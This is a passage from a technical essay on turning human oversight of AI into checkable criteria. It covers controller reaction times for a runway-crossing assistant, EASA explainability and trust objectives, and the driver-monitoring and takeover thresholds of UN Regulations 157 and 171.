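| Understand that it is wrong | 6 s | 2.4 s |
| Decide to cancel it | 3 s | 1.2 s |
| Speak to the pilot | 3 s | 0.6 s |
| Get the pilot's response | 3 s | 1.2 s |
| Total | 18 s | 3.2 s |

The average intervention takes 18 seconds, which leaves two seconds to spare. A designer who looked only at averages would approve the assistant.

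The standard deviation measures how widely the times vary around their mean. If the five steps vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.2² + 2.4² + 1.2² + 0.6² + 1.2²) = √10.44 ≈ 3.2 seconds

The 20-second limit is only about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. If the totals are roughly normally distributed, about 27% of interventions would take longer than 20 seconds and come too late, even though the average one succeeds.

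### Getting more time, or needing less

The designer could have the assistant send the permission earlier, when the aircraft is 26 seconds from the runway. That is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so fewer than 1% of interventions would be late. But the assistant would have to predict the traffic six seconds further ahead, so it might make more mistakes for the controller to catch.

A better display could also help, because understanding the problem is the slowest step and accounts for more than half of the variance in the total time. If drawing the two aircraft's paths on the display cut this step to 4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, about 5% of interventions would miss the original 20-second limit. That would be a large improvement without any extra time, but the miss rate would still be too high for a runway.

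Assuming that the step times are independent probably makes the design look better than it is. A tired controller may be slow to notice the permission, to understand it and to decide. In the extreme case, where all five steps speed up and slow down together, their standard deviations add up to 6.6 seconds, and about 11% of interventions would miss even the 26-second limit.

The calculation also leaves out cases in which the controller never notices the wrong permission. If that happens 5% of the time, no time limit will bring the failure rate below 5%.

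Surprise can also make the figures unreliable. The HAIKU paper reports that a sudden event such as a lightning strike can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. If the controller's thinking were similarly disrupted when the wrong permission appeared, she could lose all the time she had to respond. The 26-second limit is therefore a design target, and only trials with controllers can show whether they meet it.

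### Choosing a form of oversight

DIN's contents list for prEN 18229-3 has three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The reaction timeframe rules out some of them.

Retrospective review means checking the system's outputs after it produces them. It can work for an AI that ranks job applications if someone reviews the ranking before the employer sends any rejections. It cannot prevent a runway collision, but a weekly review of the tower's logs might reveal that the assistant makes most of its mistakes at dusk, which would help the manufacturer correct it.

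With alert-triggered intervention, the operator can do other work until an alarm sounds. The alarm must detect the failures that matter, and an AI may be bad at detecting its own mistakes. If the assistant gave the permission because it failed to detect the landing aircraft, an alarm that uses the same camera images may miss the aircraft too. An alarm that uses radar would be better. It could also save the controller time by showing her which two aircraft are in conflict.

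Continuous monitoring requires the operator to follow the system all the time. It is the obvious choice when there is no reliable alarm, but people find it hard to sustain the attention it requires. The HAIKU paper cites Bainbridge's conclusion that such operators need more training, so that they are ready for the rare moments when they must act. A designer who chooses continuous monitoring because alarms are expensive leaves the operator to do the work an alarm would have done.

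A tower would probably combine them, with a radar-based alarm for conflicts, the controller monitoring in heavy traffic, and a regular review of the logs. The designer would then have to check that the duties are compatible. The draft standard has a clause on "overload and conflict", and a tower controller could easily be overloaded. For example, if she is talking to another pilot for ten seconds when the wrong permission appears, her average intervention takes 28 seconds, which exceeds even the longer limit.

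The supplier may therefore want the tower's management, as the deployer, to limit how many aircraft or airports one controller handles. The draft has clauses on deployer measures of this kind. The supplier's time calculation is valid only if the deployer keeps to the limit.

### Disregard, override, reverse and stop

The draft also lists four intervention functions: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. In the tower, each has a different time limit.

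- **Disregard.** The controller takes no notice of an output. This is enough when the assistant merely suggests an order for the runway, but it does nothing about a permission that the assistant has already sent.
- **Override.** She replaces the assistant's decision with her own, for example by telling the pilot to hold position.
- **Reverse.** She undoes something that has already taken effect. She can reopen a taxiway that the assistant closed, but once an aircraft is on the runway, cancelling its permission does not remove it. She has to tell the landing aircraft to abort its landing, which is a different intervention with a different time limit.
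- **Safe state.** The assistant stops giving permissions, and aircraft wait until the controller speaks to them. Pressing the stop button does not recall the permissions that pilots already have.

A supplier who tests only the stop button has tested the function that helps least with the wrong permission, because pressing it would silence the assistant but the aircraft would continue towards the runway.

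ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability, adds the concepts of observability and transfer of control. The draft ISO/IEC 42105 extends that specification with guidance on human oversight, according to its scope statement.

A system is observable if the operator can work out its current state from what it shows her. The tower display would have to distinguish a permission the assistant is preparing from one it has sent, one the pilot has confirmed and one the controller has cancelled. If all four look the same, the controller may cancel a permission and not know whether the pilot heard her.

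Transfer of control is the handover of a task from the AI to a person or back again. It takes time, and both sides need confirmation when it is complete. Under EASA's guidance, a task can belong to the operator or the AI but not to both at once. A badly designed handover may leave it with neither. If the AI assistant fails while five aircraft are taxiing, the controller needs a list of each aircraft's current permissions before she can safely give new ones. The reaction timeframe should include the time she takes to read that list.

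### When no person is fast enough

Some risks develop too quickly for a person to intervene. If two drones detect each other three seconds before a collision, a supervisor cannot respond in time, since the tower controller needed an average of 12 seconds just to notice, understand and decide. The draft standard has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. In such cases, people must decide beforehand what the system should do, and the system needs other protection while it is running.

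One option is to narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is allowed to operate. The airport could let the assistant give crossing permissions only when no aircraft will land within three minutes, and switch it off in fog. These limits work only if something reliably detects when the conditions no longer hold. EASA therefore wants applicants to analyse what happens when the AI receives data from outside its intended conditions, and to mitigate the effects.

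An independent monitor can act where a person is too slow. In the tower, this could be a simple program that checks each permission against the radar picture and blocks it if an aircraft is close to landing. The monitor should use different sensors and a different method from the assistant, since a copy of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes.

According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA's latest draft guidance adopts this idea under the name "delegated oversight". An independent system emulates a watchful human, which is meant to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. This is a generous reading, because Article 14 is about oversight by people. A monitor may well be safer than a supervisor who always reacts too late, but it would be clearer to call it a technical safeguard and to say that nobody has control in real time.

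The system can also enter a safe state automatically. For the tower assistant this is fairly easy, because an aircraft on a taxiway can wait. A drone over a crowd cannot safely switch off its motors, so its designer has to find a safe state for each phase of the flight and make sure the drone can reach it even if a sensor fails.

The supplier could instead change what happens when the controller does nothing. If the assistant had to wait for her approval, a slow response would delay an aircraft rather than endanger it. But the controller would have to approve every routine crossing, so the assistant would save her much less work. She might also begin to approve them without checking.

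With these measures, the criterion might specify how many conflicting permissions the monitor must block, and how quickly, instead of the controller's reaction time. The applicant also has to provide stronger engineering evidence, because no operator is there to correct a mistake. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, Guillaume Soudain of EASA says that full oversight of the design phase is mandatory at every level and that Level 3B will require "extremely powerful" safety and security analyses.

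EASA was cautious even about the lower levels. In its 2024 guidance, the agency said it would not initially accept machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels for airborne equipment, which apply where a failure would do the most harm.

### Does a nominal overseer only absorb the blame?

Critics can object that an overseer who cannot act in time is there mainly to be held responsible. In the tower example, the controller would fail to stop about a quarter of the wrong permissions she tried to cancel within 20 seconds. After an accident, the supplier could point out that she had a veto and didn't use it in time. A supplier might even prefer a nominal overseer to an independent monitor, because the tower pays her salary and she takes the blame.

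EASA's levels lend this objection some support. At Level 2 the operator remains accountable for the whole operation, but at Level 2B she has only partial authority, so she can be accountable for a decision that the AI made relatively independently. EASA says that Level 3 will need specific consideration of accountability, but it regards accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice. That is hard to accept for a system that acts unless someone objects, if the person who should object often has too little time to do so.

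An imperfect overseer can still prevent accidents. The controller in the example stops nearly three-quarters of the wrong permissions that she tries to cancel, and without her all of them would go through. Operators also deal with unforeseen situations, which a monitor built for one known conflict cannot do. The FAA notes that pilots have traditionally managed failures and conditions that the aircraft's designers did not anticipate.

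Although this is a good reason to keep the controller, it does not justify blaming her when she intervenes too late. The FAA says that the designer must decide the pilot's or operator's role and ensure that a qualified person can carry it out. EASA told the conference that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations, and who remains responsible for decisions under advanced automation.

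Neither agency's text settles who is liable in court. For each function, an authority could still require the applicant to state how much time the operator has, how often trained operators succeed within that time, and who is responsible when they fail. The entry for the crossing permission would then show a 27% failure rate, and the supplier would have to redesign the assistant or accept responsibility for those failures.

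## Turning agency, explainability and trust into criteria that can be checked

Reaction time is the easiest part of human control to turn into a criterion because a stopwatch can measure it. Regulators also want operators to keep their agency, receive explanations and trust the system to the right degree. To test for any of these, a rule-maker first has to decide how it changes what an operator can do. For agency, this means identifying something an operator can do only if they have it.

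### What a "yes" leaves unproved

Agency is the operator's ability to make and act on her own decisions. Annex 5 of EASA's 2024 concept paper contains self-assessment questions about agency, adapted from a list published in 2020 by the European Commission's expert group on AI. They cover whether the applicant has procedures to stop operators from relying too much on the AI, whether those overseeing the AI have had specific training, and whether they have a way to override an operation safely.

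The supplier of the runway-crossing assistant could truthfully answer yes to all three questions, even for the version in which 27% of the controller's interventions come too late. The manual warns against over-reliance, the training course has a module on oversight, and the controller can cancel any permission by radio.

EASA links each question to objectives elsewhere in the paper, and some of these call for real evidence. The question about overriding is linked to the safety assessment, the security assessment and an objective on explanations, but the question about over-reliance is linked only to training and in-service monitoring. An applicant could follow both of those links and still not know, at approval, how often operators accept a wrong output.

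EASA replaced the original list's question about a "stop button", which it considered too prescriptive for some systems, with one about safely overriding an operation. The new question suits the tower better, because a stop button alone is not enough there. EASA also chose not to use the list's categories of human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command". They would have added little, since a controller with two seconds to act and one with two minutes could both be "on the loop".

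To turn the override question into a criterion, the supplier has to specify who overrides what, in which situation, and how often they must succeed. This criterion will be narrower than agency in the ordinary sense. For instance, *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* calls for the operator to keep a "viable and rewarding role", which no simulator trial can establish. EASA also rules out AI that could manipulate its users or make them addicted or attached to it. Checking compliance with that prohibition requires inspecting the design more than setting a pass mark.

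### The flight-deck rule and the gap in the tower

EASA bases its human factors guidance on CS 25.1302, its certification specification for the equipment that crews use in large aeroplanes. Paragraphs (a) to (c) aim to prevent errors by making the flight deck usable. Under paragraph (d), the equipment must, as far as practicable, let crews manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service, "assuming the flight crew is acting in good faith". The same requirement applies to helicopters and, under special conditions, to gas airships and vertical take-off aircraft.

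The accompanying guidance covers controls, the presentation of information, system behaviour and error management. EASA considers the rule and its guidance a valid starting point for AI that assists the pilot, and a base on which to build requirements for AI that shares the pilot's tasks.

The rule's exclusion of some pilot errors may not suit AI. Paragraph (d) does not apply to skill-related errors in flying the aeroplane by hand. EASA explains that the rule leaves out slips, meaning inappropriate actions, on the assumption that pilots have the skill to operate the aircraft. EASA expects slips to matter more with AI because pilots will have more outputs to acknowledge and more actions to approve. For example, a pilot who means to reject a new route could tap "accept" by mistake and send the aircraft the wrong way.

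CS 25.1302 sets no maximum error rate, and EASA notes that the probability of crew error is impossible to predict. This is a fair objection to a claim that pilots will accept one wrong suggestion in a million flights, but a weaker one to a pass mark for a trial, because the applicant only has to count what the pilots did under stated conditions.

Air traffic management has no equivalent rule. EASA found that Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which sets the common requirements for air traffic services, does not require human factors work in equipment design or the introduction of new technology. The regulation covers fatigue, stress, rostering and psychoactive substances. It also requires a safety assessment when a provider changes its system. The assessment must include the human elements that change, though not necessarily from a human factors perspective.

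This gap affects the crossing assistant. If the pilot reads a permission on certified cockpit equipment, a usability rule applies to her display, but no such rule applies to the display of the controller who is supposed to catch the mistake.

EASA refers suppliers to existing methods, including the Human Performance Assessment Process from SESAR, the EU's air traffic research programme. According to the HAIKU paper, this process divides human performance into roles, interface, teams and the transition to operations, and builds a structured argument that the design complies with human factors principles. A careful supplier can get good evidence this way, but the authority has no equipment specification to cite if a supplier is careless.

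### What an explanation has to achieve

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. The first is the detailed account of the model that engineers, authorities and accident investigators need, drawn partly from data recorded in service. The second, operational explainability, is the usable information operators need about how the system reached its output. EASA says explainability has to be "operationalised" before anyone can measure it, and proposes five attributes. The checks in the last column are invented for the crossing assistant.

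| Attribute | What EASA asks of the applicant | Possible check in the tower |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Present the explanation clearly and unambiguously | Controllers can say which two aircraft it refers to |
| Relevance | Let the operator judge whether the decision is appropriate | Controllers can tell safe permissions from unsafe ones |
| Level of abstraction | Match the detail to the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and her trust in the system | Controllers can read it in two seconds |
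| Timeliness | Provide it when the operator needs it, and more on request | It appears together with the permission |
| Validity | Ensure that the explanation is valid | It changes when the reason for the permission changes |

EASA suggests that an explanation could include the AI's goal, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it considered, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. A controller with 20 seconds cannot read all that. EASA warns that a long explanation takes mental effort to process, but a terse one may leave the operator without understanding.

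EASA wants the operator to be informed before the AI takes an action that will affect the operation. If an AI can lower an aircraft's undercarriage, for instance, the crew should know before it does so, because the aircraft will then fly differently. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in explaining the action in real time, and the explanation can come afterwards. Training also gives operators "latent explainability", knowledge they can draw on when there is no time to read.

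The HAIKU project's prototypes fit this pattern. The HAIKU paper reports that pilots recovering from a sudden emergency had little time for explanations. The tower assistant shows a single line, which is usually enough. A third prototype, which helps crews choose another airport, gives much more detail, and the pilots using it have more time to read it.

The time available and the consequences of an error are better reasons for adding or removing detail than the operator's trust in the system. In its advice on the level of abstraction, EASA suggests that an operator who trusts the system may accept less detail, while one who distrusts it may ask for more. A designer who followed this literally would give the least information to the operators most likely to overlook a mistake.

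Validity gets the least attention, although the other attributes are of little use without it. The objective is one sentence long, and the 2024 paper suggests no method for meeting it. Suppose the assistant displays "landing aircraft 4 minutes away" as its reason for a permission. The supplier could test it on the same scene with the aircraft 1 minute away. If the assistant still gives permission, the distance was not its real reason, and a controller who relied on the explanation would be misled about how the assistant works.

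### Confidence, and the limits of normal use

Four further objectives in EASA's paper concern what the system must detect about its own performance:

- **EXP-04:** it can indicate how confident it is in an output, based on measurement or on a calculation of uncertainty.
- **EXP-05:** it can monitor whether its inputs are within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution.
- **EXP-06:** it can monitor whether its outputs are within the specified performance boundaries.
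- **EXP-07:** it can monitor whether its confidence is at the specified level.

Inputs can all be within a system's permitted range and still be distributed differently from its training data, so range and distribution are separate checks. Rain and dusk may each be within the tower assistant's permitted range, so every image from a week of rainy evenings would pass a range check. But if the assistant was trained mostly on images from dry afternoons, its training data would contain few images like these.

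These objectives are closer to criteria than most of the others because the applicant has to specify boundaries. They still need a check that the confidence figure is accurate. If the assistant shows 99% confidence for each of 1,000 permissions, about ten should be wrong. If 40 are wrong, the figure misleads the controller even though the assistant displays it as designed.

An accurate warning can also be hard to use. Suppose ten of 1,000 permissions are wrong, and a low-confidence flag appears on eight of them but also on 5% of the 990 correct ones, or about 50. The controller then sees about 58 flags, of which only eight (14%) mark a real mistake, and she may soon learn to ignore them. The two wrong permissions without a flag are even more dangerous, because the missing flag suggests that they are safe.

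EASA therefore adds that operators must have training and procedures for dealing with these warnings (EXP-18), and must learn of unsafe operating conditions early enough to take corrective action (EXP-19). EXP-19 can be checked only if the supplier defines "early enough" for each condition. A test should also include mistakes the system makes with high confidence, since the operator gets no warning of those.

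### Teamwork, errors and failures

For AI that shares tasks with the operator, EASA adds objectives on what it calls human-AI teaming. The system should build its own representation of the situation, support the operator's awareness and, where procedures require it, ask her to cross-check a decision (HF-01 to HF-04). She must receive the information in time to intervene. In abnormal situations, the system should share its diagnosis, a proposed solution and the likely consequences (HF-06).

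Operators usually oversee the AI, but under HF-07 the AI should detect the operator's poor decisions in time-critical situations, then alert and assist her. EASA concedes that a decision can only be judged by the information the person had at the time. A criterion for HF-07 would need examples of poor decisions agreed before the test. It would also need a limit on false alarms, because an assistant that interrupts a controller's correct decision during an emergency could cause an accident.

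Under objectives HF-26 to HF-30, the applicant should minimise errors caused by the design or by poor teamwork, make the system tolerant of those that remain, and help the operator detect them. EASA expects some familiar errors to become more common. Operators may accept a wrong output without evaluating it, or leave out a task because they think the AI is doing it. Under HF-31, the system should diagnose its own failures and give the operator the information she needs.

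"Minimise" sets no threshold at which an assessor should fail the design. EASA comes close to a test in one place, where it says the applicant should demonstrate through user trials that the AI's representation of the situation matches the operator's awareness. In the tower, the supplier could pause a simulation, ask the controller which aircraft have permission to cross, and compare her answers with the assistant's list. The supplier would still have to decide how many mismatches are acceptable, and a mismatch about an aircraft near the runway should count for more than one about a parked aircraft.

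EASA has since moved this material towards regulation. The agency states that its 2024 paper is not definitive guidance, but it may apply the paper to an individual project through a certification review item, which records how the agency and the applicant will deal with a particular issue. EASA's proposed specifications in NPA 2025-07 would apply across projects. EASA has also published a comment-response document for Proposed Issue 03, which has a wider scope that matters for explanations. In the 2024 edition, EASA expected a remote supervisor to need enough information to override the AI, and saw no need for operational explainability where there is no operator.

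### Why high trust is the wrong target

Trust is an attitude, distinct from reliance, which is what the operator does. A supplier can raise trust with a friendly voice or a polished display without making the system more accurate. EASA lists other influences on trust, including the operator's beliefs, her past experience with the system and whether its decisions match her expectations. It also observes that a warning about a malfunction will not increase her trust. Such a warning is among the most useful information a system can provide, but a designer trying to maximize trust would have a reason to leave it out.

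Low trust is also a problem. Pilots and controllers in the HAIKU trials said that one serious mistake would permanently destroy their trust and that they would stop using the tool.

The better target is appropriate reliance, which needs separate measures for correct and wrong outputs because a single score can hide how a person handles each. Suppose two controllers each receive 1,000 permissions for aircraft to cross a runway, ten of them wrong. The first accepts them all and is right 99% of the time. The second cancels nine of the wrong permissions but also 20 correct ones, so she is right 97.9% of the time. The first scores higher and probably trusts the system more, but she has let ten aircraft cross in front of a landing one. The second has delayed 20 aircraft and missed one dangerous crossing.

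### Do explanations improve reliance?

Experiments give limited support to the assumption, often made by designers, that operators who see the AI's reasons will notice when the reasons are bad. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, as controllers and pilots do. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference.

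The AI in those experiments is now old, but better systems do not remove the problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Wrong recommendations similarly misled professional clinicians choosing antidepressants.

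Defenders of explanations reply that most experiments have tested the wrong kind. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, because both gave them something to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze.

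Another kind of explanation compares the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. These explanations improved people's ability to decide without the AI more than ordinary explanations did, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. That skill is valuable in an operator who may have to take over, but improving it is not direct evidence that people rely on the AI more appropriately.

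Changing the interface may work better than changing the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried designs that made 199 participants think before accepting the AI's suggestion, for example by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A supplier that chose its interface by a satisfaction survey could therefore choose the least safe one.

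In the tower, drawing the paths of the two aircraft would probably help the controller more than a sentence defending the permission, because she can compare the drawing with what she sees on the runway. Asking for her own decision first would take time she does not have. None of these experiments tested controllers with an aircraft 20 seconds from the runway, so they cannot show which design is best in that situation. But they are a good reason to require the supplier to test the display with and without the explanation, using real controllers. If the explanation makes controllers accept more wrong permissions, the supplier should remove it, even if they like it.

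### The 165 requirements

The most detailed attempt to turn such principles into design requirements for aviation is *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, by Barry Kirwan of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. He began with the kinds of AI likely to reach cockpits and control towers and reviewed about seventy years of human factors research for relevant ideas. He then derived new requirements from the gap between existing ones and these future systems, drawing on the SESAR process, CS 25.1302, EASA's guidance and the AI Act. EASA's guidance shares 51 of the 165 requirements.

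The set is larger than EASA's because it also covers matters such as staffing and well-being. The examples below are shortened, and the last two come from an earlier version of the paper. The printed counts add up to 167, two more than the stated total.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Do operators take part in identifying hazards? |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Can the operator reject a task that the AI gives her? |
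| Sense-making | 44 | Can she see which data the AI ignored? |
| Communication | 21 | Does the AI avoid mimicking emotions? |
| Teamworking | 11 | Are there enough skilled people to recover if the AI fails? |
| Errors and failures | 13 | Has she seen examples of wrong AI advice in simulator training? |
| Competencies and training | 18 | Has the organisation dealt with the risk of losing skills? |
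| Organisational readiness | 25 | Are operators comfortable with their legal liability? |

Kirwan applied the set to three prototypes between December 2023 and January 2025, typically spending a full day with each design team. One prototype helps a lone pilot recover from a startling event by detecting the startle and highlighting the instrument to look at. The others were the airport-choice assistant and the tower assistant. The teams answered each question with "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided", and justified their answer.

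The exercise improved the designs. For the startle assistant, it raised 27 issues, which led to changes such as a clearer indication of whether the AI was on, and to plans for measuring workload. The teams found the questions useful and sometimes provocative. This is good evidence that the questions work as a design aid, although it comes from the project that produced them.

The answers are less convincing as proof of safety. One question is whether the operator trusts the AI without over-trusting it and has learned to recognise its malfunctions. The recorded answer is yes, but according to the justification, nobody had taught the participants to recognise malfunctions. They avoided over-trusting the AI because they knew it was a prototype, and that caution may disappear once the product is certified. Another question is whether the workload lets the operator stay proactive except for short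 periods. For the startle assistant, the answer is again yes, on the grounds that the pilot is reacting only briefly.

None of the 43 requirements printed in the journal article has a numerical threshold, so none is a complete criterion as written. An inspector could check some of them directly, such as whether the system keeps logs for analysis after a failure. Others depend on words such as "sufficient", which two assessors could reasonably interpret differently.

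According to the earlier version, Kirwan deliberately phrased the requirements as questions to support designers, and did not intend them as a tool for certification. He also considers the field too new to dictate exactly how a design should satisfy each requirement. An applicant who wants to use the set as evidence has to add measurable criteria. For example, "Can the human detect errors by the AI?" needs a list of errors, a time limit and a minimum share that operators must detect.

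### Three principles rewritten

The table at the end of this section turns agency, explainability and trust into checkable criteria for the crossing assistant. Each row isolates a different ability. In the agency trial, an alarm alerts the controller to a wrong permission, so the trial measures only whether she can stop it in time. In the explainability trial, she judges permissions but does not act on them. In the reliance trial, she has to notice during ordinary work that something is wrong, without being told.

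All the thresholds are invented, but a supplier could derive real ones from the risk the authority accepts. Suppose one permission in 10,000 is wrong. If the controller fails to challenge 2% of the wrong permissions and acts too late on another 1%, about 3% of them go uncorrected, or one in 333,000 of all permissions. At an airport with 200 crossings a day, that is one uncorrected mistake about every four and a half years. Not every such mistake would cause a collision, but the authority might still find this too frequent and demand a better assistant, a stricter threshold or an independent monitor.

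The calculation assumes that the controller doesn't get worse at catching mistakes when the assistant is more likely to make them. If bad light confuses both of them, more mistakes will get through than calculated, so the trials should include bad light.

| Principle | Operator | Condition | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Licensed tower controller trained on the assistant | An alarm announces a wrong permission 20 seconds before the aircraft reaches the runway, while she is talking to another pilot | Whether the taxiing pilot confirms the cancellation before reaching the runway | Yes in at least 99% of trials |
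| Explainability | The same, including newly qualified controllers | A permission appears with its explanation, in good and bad light; half of the permissions are wrong | Whether she says correctly, within 6 seconds, if the crossing is safe | At least 98% of wrong and 95% of correct permissions, and a better result than without the explanation |
| Trust, as appropriate reliance | The same, after three months of using the assistant | Ordinary traffic in good and bad light, with no alarm and with rare, unannounced wrong permissions | Share of wrong permissions she does not try to cancel, and share of correct ones she cancels | At most 2% of the wrong and 3% of the correct permissions |

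## Setting attention and takeover criteria: the rules for automated driving

UN vehicle rules contain real pass marks, unlike the invented ones for the runway-crossing assistant. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself within its lane. While the system is on, the driver may do other things, as far as national traffic law allows, but must be ready to take over when the car issues a takeover request.

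The system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original rules limited it to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but only cars that can change lanes by themselves during an automatic stop may exceed 60 km/h.

### Judging whether the driver is available

The car must check continuously that the driver could take over. If she leaves her seat for more than one second or unbuckles her belt, the car must issue a takeover request. It must also monitor her for signs of availability, such as blinking, a conscious movement of the head or body, or use of a control that only the driver operates. If it has not detected at least two different signs in the last 30 seconds, it must treat her as unavailable and warn her immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without a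 suitable response, the car must issue a takeover request.

Two indicators are safer than one because either can be wrong. A camera may misread the eyes of a driver in sunglasses, and a hand resting on a button reveals little about the driver's state. The manufacturer chooses the indicators and must justify the combination with documented evidence. The clause sets a time window but no error rate, so the technical service (the laboratory that tests the car for the approval authority) must judge whether the monitoring is accurate enough.

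The availability criterion is also easy to meet. A driver watching a film on the car's display meets it by blinking and shifting in her seat, even if she has no idea what is in front of her. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, such a driver could act but does not know what to do. Regulation 157 addresses this partly by requiring the car to switch off the film as soon as it requests a takeover.

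### From the takeover request to a stop

The car must issue the takeover request as soon as it detects a failure or an unexpected problem, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. The request must include a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds it must intensify and, if the car is moving, include a vibration or another warning that the driver can feel. The car continues to drive itself in the meantime.

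If the driver does not respond, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The car must wait at least ten seconds after the start of the request before beginning the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once. The clause sets no maximum wait and does not require a certain share of drivers to respond within the ten seconds.

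For an event known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before reaching it if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres during a ten-second wait and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². Unless it slows down during the wait, it must issue the request at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres would be enough.

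A car can travel much further if its driver is unconscious. Suppose she faints just after two indicators have confirmed that she is available. The car may take 30 seconds to classify her as unavailable and warn her for another 15. It must then wait ten more seconds before it starts to stop. At 130 km/h, it would cover almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds with nobody able to take over. This is acceptable only because the car must avoid collisions by itself throughout, including by braking as hard as it can in an emergency.

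### What counts as taking over

The driver can always intervene, but Regulation 157 distinguishes deliberate interventions from accidental ones. Turning the wheel overrides the car's steering if the force and duration exceed a "reasonable threshold", which the manufacturer sets and must justify. The threshold must depend partly on whether the driver is attentive. Braking harder than the car does overrides its control of speed. If the driver's hands are off the wheel, pressing the brake pedal firmly enough triggers a takeover request, but braking does not switch the system off.

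After a request to take over, the driver can also do so by holding the wheel, but the system may switch off in response only if it confirms that she is attentive. It can confirm this by detecting that she is looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or moving her head mainly towards the driving task.

Once the system is off, the car must not switch automatically to another function that continuously steers or controls speed. Otherwise a driver who believed she had full control might be sharing it with a different system. The car may still reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking must remain available.

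### When the driver must keep watching

The rules for driver assistance are stricter about attention because the driver remains responsible for the driving at all times. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) covers systems that help with steering and speed but cannot handle every situation. According to its introduction, drivers tend to supervise a system less as it gets better. The car must therefore monitor the driver's hands and eyes.

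A driver's eyes count as off the task when they are directed away from every area relevant to driving at that moment. The manufacturer defines those areas but is not allowed to include the dashboard. A driver who has looked away must look back for at least 200 milliseconds, or longer if the situation requires it, before the system may treat her as attentive again. Because drivers could meet this requirement with a series of quick glances, the manufacturer must also have a strategy for repeated short looks away.

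The table adds up the longest delays the two regulations allow at each step, assuming the driver never responds. The figures for Regulation 171 come from its original 2024 text and apply above 10 km/h. Under Regulation 157, if every previous step takes as long as the rule permits, the stop can begin after 55 seconds at the earliest.

| Step | Eyes off the road (Regulation 171) | Hands off the wheel (Regulation 171) | No sign that the driver is available (Regulation 157) |
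|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if she is watching the road | 30 s |
| Stronger warning | 8 s | 15 s or 20 s | 49 s |
| Instruction to take over | 13 s | None required | 45 s |
| Automatic stop begins | 18 s | 25 s or 30 s | 55 s or later |

If the car has to begin this kind of stop more than once, the driver must lose access to the system for the rest of the journey. This gives an inattentive driver a reason to change her behaviour, unlike a warning she can silence by touching the wheel.

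A driver can look away from the road for five seconds before the first warning, which is still a long time in a car that may need the driver to intervene at any moment. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 180 metres in that time. According to the regulation, the monitoring also cannot directly detect cognitive disengagement, so a driver who watches the road while thinking about something else meets the eye criterion. Evidence from cars in service is needed to show whether the warnings prevent crashes.

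Rules requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel are already loosening. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026), a warning from the European road safety group ETSC, reports that UN delegates endorsed standards in January that permit hands-off driving on motorways and let the car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. An April proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, would let manufacturers withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. When drivers' hands are off the wheel, judging whether they are attentive depends more on the eye criterion.

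### The new regulation on automated driving systems

WP.29, the UN forum that writes these rules, adopted a much broader regulation on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185, on 24 June 2026. It does not cover driver assistance. An identical set of rules forms part of a separate agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. The secretary of the responsible working party expects the UN regulation to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

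The regulation contains fewer strict thresholds than its predecessor. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March that the draft relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. China's representative said her country's own regulation would build on the same draft but add more detailed provisions.

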